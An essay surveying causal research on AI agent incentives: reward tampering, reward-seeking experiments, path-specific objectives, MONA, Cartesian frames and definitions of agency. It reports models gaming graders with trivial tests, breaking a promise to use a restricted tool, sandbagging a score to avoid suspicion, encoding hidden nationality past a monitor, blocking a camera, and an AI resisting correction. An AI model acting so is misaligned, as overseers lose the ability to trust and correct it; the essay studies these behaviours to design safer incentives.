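If training doesn't reliably give a standard agent the goal of maximizing reward, it may not give a redesigned agent the goal of satisfying its current reward function either. This weakens both the warning that standard agents will tamper with their reward and the guarantees that redesigned agents won't. Turner's robot judges the button by the values it already has, like the current-reward agent that takes future changes to its reward function into account. On this view, wireheading is less likely, but the agent may still resist correction. Turner quotes a remark by Quintin Pope that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

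How close training comes to the limit is a question for experiments. The standard agents in REALab learned to pursue corrupted reward, but they were in a small room where they could come across the blocks while exploring, and Turner's argument allows for that case. Language models are a harder test because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner did not analyse this case in the essay and has since dropped the argument that such reasoning would arrive too late to matter.

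Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested it on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they intervened on the belief. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and papers, which told one copy that graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, and told the other copy the reverse. The measure is

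grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

Across 14 coding tests, the gap tended to grow during training. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without that tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

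This is strong evidence that reward-seeking is more than a theoretical limit. It doesn't show that these models value reward for its own sake, because the definition also covers a model that pleases its grader for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. The experiments also tested whether models did what they thought the grader wanted, not whether they would change the grader, so they give more support to the premise of the tampering analysis, that agents seek reward, than to its prediction that such agents will tamper.

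Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that comes closer to tampering, from a report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model bypassed the test without changing the scoring program.

*Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns against concentrating on reward alone. It argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. Each would need its own utility node in a causal influence diagram, and a design that removes every tampering path to the reward might leave a path to one of these nodes.

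## Early 2022 onward: objectives that exclude chosen causal paths

The recommender that scores posts against its users' original opinions and the agent that scores the future with its current reward function both hold one variable at a value that the agent's action can't affect. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this into a general method. The designer picks a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to an end, then trains the agent only on the effects of its actions that bypass that part.

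### Delicate state

The method is for what Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state, which is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs to reward, and a recommender that got more reward by changing people's beliefs could do a lot of damage.

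State can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical way to rank its possible values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. The law may forbid a reward, as when a trading system could gain by moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to political consequences. A reward may also be impossible to enforce because the state is the reward function itself, which makes reward tampering a special case.

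Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state has a third property, *stability*, which means that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a mallet. Similarly, a program that makes you type a full sentence before it deletes your files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker.

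### Scoring an action as if the default had happened

In the earlier recommender example, clicks = 2 + 3 × opinion shift + appeal. We can add a third post, about sport, which has an appeal of 1 and, like the heated post, shifts opinions by 1. A system that maximizes clicks will choose it because it gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 clicks.

To build a path-specific objective, the designer first chooses a default action, here the calm post. Under that default, the delicate state would be an opinion shift of 0. The system then scores every candidate post as if the opinion shift were 0, while still counting all the post's other effects.

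| Post | Appeal | Opinion shift | Actual clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heated | −1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sport | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

In general, if Z is the delicate state and ā is the default action, the score of an action a is the nested counterfactual

E[U_{a, Z_ā}]

which is the expected utility of doing a when Z takes the value it would have had under ā. Subtracting the default's own score gives the path-specific effect, a quantity that Pearl defined in 2001 to measure what a cause does along chosen routes. Showing sport instead of calm gains 4 clicks in total, but only 1 of them comes by a permitted route. The subtraction lowers every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which post wins.

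The value Z_ā is the same whichever post the system considers, so in the diagram of the new objective, no path leads from the choice of post through opinions to the score. The graphical criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on opinions. Posts still affect opinions in the real world, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent's incentives depend on the model in which its training makes it optimal, and that model has no arrow from posts to opinions.

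Longer tasks require removing more arrows, because an action can affect a delicate state indirectly. For example, a post might make someone visit the site more often, and frequent visits might then change their opinions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove the arrows into all later delicate states, both from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. They also assume a policy for the agent's future actions, which leaves a single decision to analyse.

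The sport post wins with a score of 3, and the user's opinions still shift by 1. The shift neither raises nor lowers the score, which would still be 3 if the post shifted opinions by 100.

The agent can still react to delicate state. In a small test by Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which scores its plans as if the person stayed put, takes the long one. The researchers then made this agent move at random a tenth of the time. When it knocked the person into the river by accident, it went on to take the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push, while the ordinary agent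 scored −1 after the penalty.

### What experiments can't measure

Computing the score requires knowing how one post would do if the user had the opinions that another post would have produced. Experiments can establish this when only one time step matters, but usually can't in longer tasks.

Suppose half of all users become frequent visitors after seeing the sport post, and half do after seeing the calm post. Frequent visits change a user's opinions, and only frequent visitors with changed opinions click. An experiment that shows each user one post will then get clicks from half of each group. The path-specific score of sport, however, combines the visits that sport would cause with the opinions that calm would cause in the same user. The experimental data are the same whether the two posts attract the same users or opposite halves of the population, but the score differs. It is 0.5 if they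 attract the same users and 0 if they attract opposite halves, because then everyone whom sport attracts would have kept their old opinions after the calm post.

The designer therefore has to model how the same user would respond to each post, which can't be learned from the data. In a simulator, the designer can find this out by running one user twice with the same random inputs. Outside a simulator, the answer depends on assumed functions, and Dawid objected to this dependence in counterfactuals generally.

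Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the delicate state under the default:

- A *policy baseline* simulates what would happen if the agent followed some trusted policy.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how the delicate state usually changes.
- A *fixed state* simply keeps its present value.

None of these estimates depends on the action under consideration, so each removes the ICI even when inaccurate. An inaccurate estimate will still give the agent misleading scores.

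Several earlier designs are versions of this method. For example, current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed state, and counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, the agent foundations researcher who invented the quantilizer, proposed a precursor in which an agent maximizes a quantity while ignoring its own influence through some channel. The causal work took up this idea and extended it to several time steps.

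### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that David Krueger and two co-authors published in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and learn from whether users click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. Users also grow more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones. This selection favours recommenders whose users have developed predictable tastes.

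The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but considered it acceptable to influence loyalty, since a service may reasonably earn loyalty by being good. They applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. The fixed-state version calculated this score as if users had kept their initial preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, using 20 environments and 2,000 steps per run.

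All three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did best, by a small margin. Accuracy stayed about the same and loyalty changed as much as before, so the method affected only what it was meant to. It added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger's own remedy, which keeps moving recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and they then caused more drift.

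But preferences drifted under every method, and even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift. In this simulation, seeing a topic always makes people like it more, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics repeatedly. Because preferences here are unstable, removing the incentive reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much drift would be best, because they don't know how a recommender ought to affect people's preferences.

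### When a side effect follows the goal

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman had raised a related objection to the recommender design of Carey and colleagues in 2021. They argued that if the delicate state carries information about utility, an agent may influence it systematically without having any incentive to.

This can happen because the agent learns the wrong model. Suppose the recommender has data only on the calm and heated posts. One explanation for the heated post's extra clicks is that the changed opinions add 3 clicks and the post itself loses 1. Another is that the post itself adds 2 clicks and opinions have no effect. Both fit the data perfectly. Under the second explanation, holding opinions fixed changes nothing, so the heated post still scores 4 and the recommender keeps showing it.

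It can also happen when the model is right, as with the sport post. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing. A recommender whose only objective is to show interesting content will radicalize that user just as reliably as one whose objective benefits from the radicalization.

They accept the objection and point out that it applies equally to the earlier designs that their method generalizes, although it had not been acknowledged for those designs. One harmful example can prove a system unstable, but proving stability is much harder. Anything manipulable is by definition unstable under some behaviour, so the question is how likely an agent is to find that behaviour by accident. They think stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that engineers can isolate, and for things that already withstand competing pressures,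 such as political preferences. Their own example of radicalizing content makes the second case less convincing. A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues introduced a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, for variables that an agent will affect whether or not it means to.

The method makes the same partial progress on the human manipulation problem in "Embedded Agency" as the earlier recommender design. The designer must still identify and measure people's beliefs, and must also decide which of them are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide reality into the nodes of a graph.

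### Cutting the paths through the agent's future

Farquhar later led a team at Google DeepMind that tried a different approach, which doesn't require anyone to list what is delicate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes every path that runs through the agent's own future rewards.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, neither of them sufficient alone. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent at step i chooses its action to maximize

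rᵢ + expected later rewards

so it has a reason to take a step that makes later cheating possible. MONA replaces this with

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

where rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight.

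The causal argument applies the ICI criterion. In the diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from the current action through each later state to a later reward, so the agent may have an ICI on all of those states. In MONA's diagram, only the immediate reward and the approval are utility nodes. No later state or reward lies on a path to either of them, so the agent has no ICI on later states or rewards. It does have an ICI on the approval, so it still has a reason to make its action look better to the overseer than it is.

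MONA's agents can in principle outperform their overseers. Suppose the approval for an action equals the future reward that an expert would expect to earn after it. The agent then picks the action after which the expert would expect to earn the most, and a standard theorem shows that an agent that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

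Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. They gave both methods the same rewards, but under MONA, later rewards did not affect the training of earlier steps.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check how much they covered. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on hidden, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.

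In the second, the same kind of model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected, while an applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because its summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. For one applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, it wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when she was English. Changing the nationality on the applications sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but had no effect on that of the MONA model, which was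 about as high as possible without using nationality.

In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation that the model learned to hide its reasoning because of the monitor. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

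The third environment is a grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Agents learned to do this only when they planned more than one step ahead. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which brought them closer to the horizon at which they began to cheat.

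A fourth test, a series of auctions between two agents, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion, but the agents tried several ways of colluding and did not settle on any.

Filan (2025), interviewing the MONA researcher David Lindner, questioned the result on test cases. If the first step rewards only correctness, easy tests earn as much reward as thorough ones, so nothing in MONA discourages writing easy tests. Lindner replied that the grading model probably also preferred more comprehensive tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He thought this preference made the experiment more realistic, since a human grader would also find trivial tests odd. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly disfavors the first step of a hack, even without understanding where it leads.

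### What the overseer may know

If approval depends on actual outcomes, the incentive returns. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval. Training did not reward the model for cooperating with its future self, but it did reward cooperating with the frozen copy, and the model again learned to signal nationality through tone.

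Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways for the overseer to approve actions. At the safest end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which rules out any plan they couldn't carry out. A less strict overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the hack without knowing about it. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

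This restriction also limits what the agent can achieve. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled the best human players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never find such a move. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacks.

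MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming test, some models wrote code that listed each test's input and returned the expected output. The researchers prevented this with a penalty for long code. They recommend steps small enough for people to judge reliably, but a very capable system might do serious harm even in a short step.

Filan also raised with Lindner an objection that Richard Ngo had published in 2020. An overseer who judges an action has to imagine its consequences, and can be misled about them. Someone might approve the first paragraph of a book because they imagine it becoming a bestseller, when the finished book would be propaganda for AI. The causal analysis supports Ngo's claim that the incentive to mislead the overseer remains, because that incentive works through the overseer's approval.

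The theorem also does not guarantee that a trained model will avoid long-term plots. An agent might take the first step of a hack because it looks good for other reasons, then discover how to exploit that step. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that a model could develop a "character" of its own and pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. Demski and Garrabrant's subsystem alignment problem concerns optimisers of this kind, and a diagram of the training objective has no node for their aims.

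### Replacing the perfect overseer

The camera experiment calculated approval from a policy that already behaved well. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, instead calculated it with simple classifiers trained on examples. The classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack, and approval was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares Heath's best result with the figures for neural network agents in the MONA team's released data.

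| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent rarely pushed even one box into the hole, and as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each configuration only once. With longer training, they might learn the task or start blocking the camera.

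## Late 2022 onward: defining which parts of the world are an agent

A designer who wants to stop a recommender from gaining by changing its users' opinions must first decide that the recommender is the agent, its choice of post is the decision and clicks are the goal. Influence diagrams start from these judgements. These judgements are easy to make for a single program with one training objective, but harder for a company, an AI system built from several networks, or Emmy, who has to find the boundary between herself and the world from inside that world. Garrabrant worked on this problem in 2020 and 2021 as part of the research on embedded agency. In August 2022 the causal researchers published their own answer, based on experiments.

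### A table of options

A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the ways the agent could choose to be and whose columns are the ways the environment could be. Each cell holds the possible world that results from combining them. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), Garrabrant defines a frame over a set of worlds W as a triple (A, E, ·), where A is the set of options (the rows), E is the set of environments (the columns), and the function · maps an option a and an environment e to a world a · e in W.

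One of Garrabrant's examples is about an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

Garrabrant derives the equivalents of inputs and outputs from the table instead of listing them in the frame. An agent can *ensure* a property if some row contains only worlds with that property, and can *prevent* it if some row contains no such world. If it can do both, it *controls* the property. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but it doesn't control the rain, because every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

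An agent *observes* a property if it can make its choice depend on that property. This means that for any two rows, the table must also have a row that matches the first in worlds with the property and the second in worlds without it. The agent above can't observe rain, because no row combines "umbrella, rain" with "no umbrella, sun". If the agent can look out of the window before it leaves, rain becomes observable, because the table gains one row for taking the umbrella only in rain and another for taking it only in sun.

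Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe a property it controls, as long as at least one environment is possible. If an agent that controls whether it has an umbrella could also observe whether it has one, it could adopt the policy of having one exactly when it doesn't, which is impossible. Garrabrant sees a hint of time in this result, since the facts an agent can observe have to come before the facts it controls.

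If we add a column in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, every row contains a world with the meteor. The agent then no longer controls even whether it has an umbrella, but it can still ensure that it has one if there is no meteor. The frame can therefore include worlds in which the agent never exists.

The same worlds also fit other tables. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent. If we put all four original worlds in a single row, the agent has nothing to decide. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use this freedom to describe agents inside other agents. A sales department is a subagent of its corporation, and a personal assistant may be a subagent of both. A person who has made a commitment is also a subagent of the same person beforehand, who had more options. Frames can also differ in detail, for example by merging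 worlds that differ only in the colour of someone's socks.

"Embedded Agency" criticized theories of agents for treating the boundary between agent and environment as a basic feature of the world. Garrabrant keeps the boundary but makes it one of many possible ways to divide up the world. This requires the theory to take free choice as its starting point. A frame contains no goals and no information about what the agent will actually do. The mathematics is the same whether a table lists a person's options or the weather's. To apply a frame to a world that runs on deterministic physical laws, someone must first decide which part to treat as making choices.

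### Time without given variables

The slides for Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list three "conceptual parents" of the theory: Hutter's model of an agent, game theory and Pearl's causality. Pearl's methods start from a given list of variables. Garrabrant wanted to start from the possible worlds alone and derive the variables from them, and in 2021 he proposed finite factored sets as a way to do this. The podcast episode AXRP's *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces the problem with a game of chess, in which your next move affects the result, my guess about that effect influences my move, and my move influences yours. Garrabrant wanted to model such dependencies without first assuming concepts like belief or agency.

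In this theory, a variable is any way of sorting the possible worlds into groups. A *factorization* is a set of variables, called factors, that work like coordinates, in that choosing one group from each picks out exactly one world. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are independent if their histories share no factor. One variable comes before another if its history is only part of the other's.

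As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we have records from a rain sensor:

| | Sensor shows "rain" | Sensor shows "dry" |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 18% of days | 2% of days |
| Dry | 8% of days | 72% of days |

Rain and the reading are correlated, but we can't tell from these two variables alone which causes the other, because a diagram with the arrow in either direction fits the data. We can also sort the four worlds by whether the reading is correct. It is correct on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days, so correctness is independent of rain. Correctness isn't independent of the reading, because "rain" is right only 69% of the time and "dry" is right 97% of the time. The factors are therefore rain and correctness. Rain's history contains only rain, but the reading's history contains both factors because we need both to work it out. We can therefore conclude that rain comes first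 without intervening on the sensor.

This inference assumes that the independence isn't a coincidence. Someone using Pearl's methods could get the same answer by adding correctness as a third variable, but they would have to think of adding it. Garrabrant's theory covers every variable that the set of worlds allows, which is a lot to search, since even ten worlds can be sorted into groups in 115,975 ways. The theory also puts variables in order without identifying any of them as an agent's decision.

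### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

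The running example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ordinary causal influence diagram (CID) is a chain from the mouse's decision D to its position X to its utility U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese.

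If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The best choice changes with p and q:

| p (goes where it meant to) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a mechanised causal graph, which gives each variable an extra node, its mechanism, specifying how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanisms of the position and the utility are p and q, and the mechanism of the decision is the mouse's policy. Arrows run from p and q to the policy, because the mouse would choose differently if either changed. The cheese comes after the decision in the chain, but its mechanism is a cause of the policy. Kenton and colleagues note that this is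 close to Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past.

The mouse can adapt only if it knows about the change. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse in the squares many times, and the mouse learns only from earlier rounds. An intervention on a mechanism moves the cheese in every round, so the mouse learns the new odds. An ordinary intervention moves the cheese in a single round, after the mouse has finished learning, so the mouse can't respond. Later work used this distinction between interventions to compare decision theories.

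### Finding the agent by experiment

The experimenter draws the graph by testing each pair of variables, including mechanisms. To test for an arrow from W to V, they intervene to hold everything else fixed, vary W, and check whether V changes. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so the experimenter needs to run more experiments to find out which of them relates to its goal.

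These experiments cut a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, its policy stops responding to the ice, so the mouse cared about its position only as a means to something else. The utility has no effects to cut off, so the policy's response to the cheese passes this test. It also passes a second test, because it disappears when the decision no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms that passes both tests *terminal*. A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism sends one. Terminal arrows also connect the decisions and utilities that belong to the same agent.

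The procedure provably recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions. The agents must play optimally after every intervention on a mechanism and break ties in a fixed order. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a single connected group, separate from those of other agents. This last assumption fails for a human and a robot assistant who share one goal, so the procedure mistakes them for a single agent.

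The definition also implies that a trained AI system may not be an agent by itself. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed weights can change its behaviour when someone describes a new situation in the prompt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and count learning from a prompt as one of its most advanced forms.

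### Two diagrams corrected

In 2019 Paul Christiano privately questioned the incentive analysis, using an actor-critic system as his example. It seems reasonable to draw the critic as the only agent, with the accuracy of its scores as its goal. That diagram shows no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on the state of the world, yet the whole system clearly tries to influence that state.

The actor's policy receives a terminal arrow from the mechanism of the score it gets, so the actor is an agent too. If actions start to affect the world differently, the critic changes how it scores them, and the actor changes its policy in response. If the experimenter holds the critic's scoring rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond. The criterion for a single agent therefore doesn't apply to this system, and Kenton and colleagues leave a criterion for several agents to future work.

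Kenton and colleagues also correct an example from their own group, the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Its CID rules out an ICI on users' changed opinions. But if the prediction model learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. Only the mechanised graph contains this path. They conclude that the graphical test for incentives is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule has incoming arrows. A designer can't check this condition on the CID, so a safety argument based only on a CID is incomplete.

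### Choosing the variables

Which variables the procedure labels as decisions and utilities depends on which variables the experiments include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its reading is correct. With all three variables, the procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correctness as a utility. If the blueprint is left out, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if correctness is left out instead, the thermometer becomes the utility. Each labeling makes sense for someone interested only in the included variables, but none is the correct labeling for the world as a whole.

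Both lines of research therefore ended up with agents that exist relative to a frame, but they leave different things for someone to supply:

| Account | Someone must supply | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian frames | an agent's options, the environments, and the resulting worlds | what the agent controls and observes, and its subagents |
| Finite factored sets | possible worlds and their probabilities | variables and their order in time |
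| *Discovering Agents* | variables, and a way to set each one and its mechanism | decisions, goals, and the agents they belong to |

MacDermott and colleagues suggest a link between the last two rows. In terms of finite factored sets, they say, one could interpret an agent's behaviour as answering a more detailed question than its goal does. A mechanism would then be a coarser description of its variable rather than a separate thing in the world.

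The essay *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* argues that using variables like "the critic's score" hides most of the work of defining them. All we have is the enormous network of individual computations in a training run, and it isn't obvious what setting a high-level variable would mean there. The essay compares this to total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on heart disease. Setting the total to 200 has no definite effect on risk, because the effect depends on how much of each kind makes up the total. To use invented numbers, if the risk is the amount of the harmful kind minus the amount of the protective kind, then 150 harmful and 50 protective gives a risk of 100, while 100 of each gives a risk of 0.

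The essay's remedy comes from a 2017 paper by Paul Rubenstein and co-authors. A high-level variable is acceptable if every low-level way of setting it to a given value has the same high-level effects. This test can reject bad variables, but it doesn't provide a way to find good ones. It also requires a trusted low-level model, and Emmy's world is too big for her to have one that covers all of it.

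Readers of *Discovering Agents* raised related objections online. One argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. The same reader noted that people can change their policy after a single event, which blurs the line between mechanisms that change slowly and variables that change every round. Another thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents, since someone still has to decide what counts as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex does. A co-author replied that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so reflexes result from a decision by evolution. The co-author added that variables and mechanisms separate naturally when a situation repeats and one knows its ordinary variables. The co-author also saw the experiments' value as mainly conceptual, and thought it mattered that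 someone could run them in principle, even if nobody can run a program that lists all the agents in the world.

In a later discussion, another reader objected that something has to divide up the world and judge what causes what, and that an AI might do this differently from people. Everitt answered that the variables define a frame of reference, and that each variable needs a measurement all observers would agree on and a definite way to set it. Causal relationships are then objective, because an experiment gives the same distribution of results whoever performs it. The model therefore doesn't need to include an observer. If a person and a sensor identify purple cubes in different ways, they are measuring different variables. Everitt accepted that this could become a problem with superintelligent systems, but said that natural language has the same problem.

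This reply works for an experimenter who can stay outside the diagram, as someone testing a mouse usually can. It doesn't help Emmy much. To test for an arrow between two variables, she would have to hold all the others fixed, including her own policy if it is one of them. But her policy also determines which experiments she performs. Even for an outside experimenter, the assumption fails if the system can tell when someone is testing it, because the experimenter's behaviour is then another cause of what it does. Cartesian frames don't need interventions, but only because someone has already written down the agent's options.

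### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues list eight ways in which a system can be more or less of an agent, including its range of options, its influence, how quickly it adapts and how consistently it pursues a goal. They say the Go program AlphaGo pursues its goal more consistently than a person does but has far fewer options.

In 2024 MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt proposed a single number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimizes that function predicts it well. The prediction gives each action a a probability proportional to

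exp(β × expected utility of a)

where β is the strength of the supposed preference, chosen to fit the behaviour as well as possible. The score is how much better this predicts the action than a uniform guess does.

In the original example, the mouse's two options have expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the mouse always goes right, the best prediction is always correct and a uniform guess is correct half the time, so the score is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If it goes right 80% of the time, the score is about 0.28 bits. If it chooses at random, the score is 0. A wind-up toy that always rolls right would also score 1 bit in this set-up, so telling it apart from the mouse requires moving the cheese and measuring again.

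Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their weaker examples is a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from searching for cheese. The measure gives every behaviour there a score of 0, which seems right, since such a grid provides no evidence either way. They accept that problems of this sort are fixable, and mention later work in which Everitt and others first estimate a language model's capabilities and then check whether it uses them to pursue its task.

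Their argument about how specific a goal is is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or something yellow. These goals all get the same score until an experiment separates them, and there is always a more specific one. They also object that a CID treats the agent's behaviour as uncaused. Modelling two mice that react to each other requires game theory, and the computation needed to solve such models can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

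Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large AI models, since the networks and tasks were artificial and the researchers tried only a few classifiers on raw weights.

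Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They would rather watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. Much of this is compatible with Everitt's position. Two observers who agree on the variables, the utility function and the experiments will calculate the same score for the mouse. But observers may disagree about which utility functions to test, and a safety evaluator who doesn't test a dangerous utility function won't detect it.

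### When a group is one agent

Kenton and colleagues had also drawn a simpler diagram of the actor-critic system that leaves out the critic. It has one agent, which maximizes the real reward and has an ICI on the state of the world. They called this diagram accurate but less detailed, and didn't prove that it was accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved this as part of a theory of when a group counts as a single agent.

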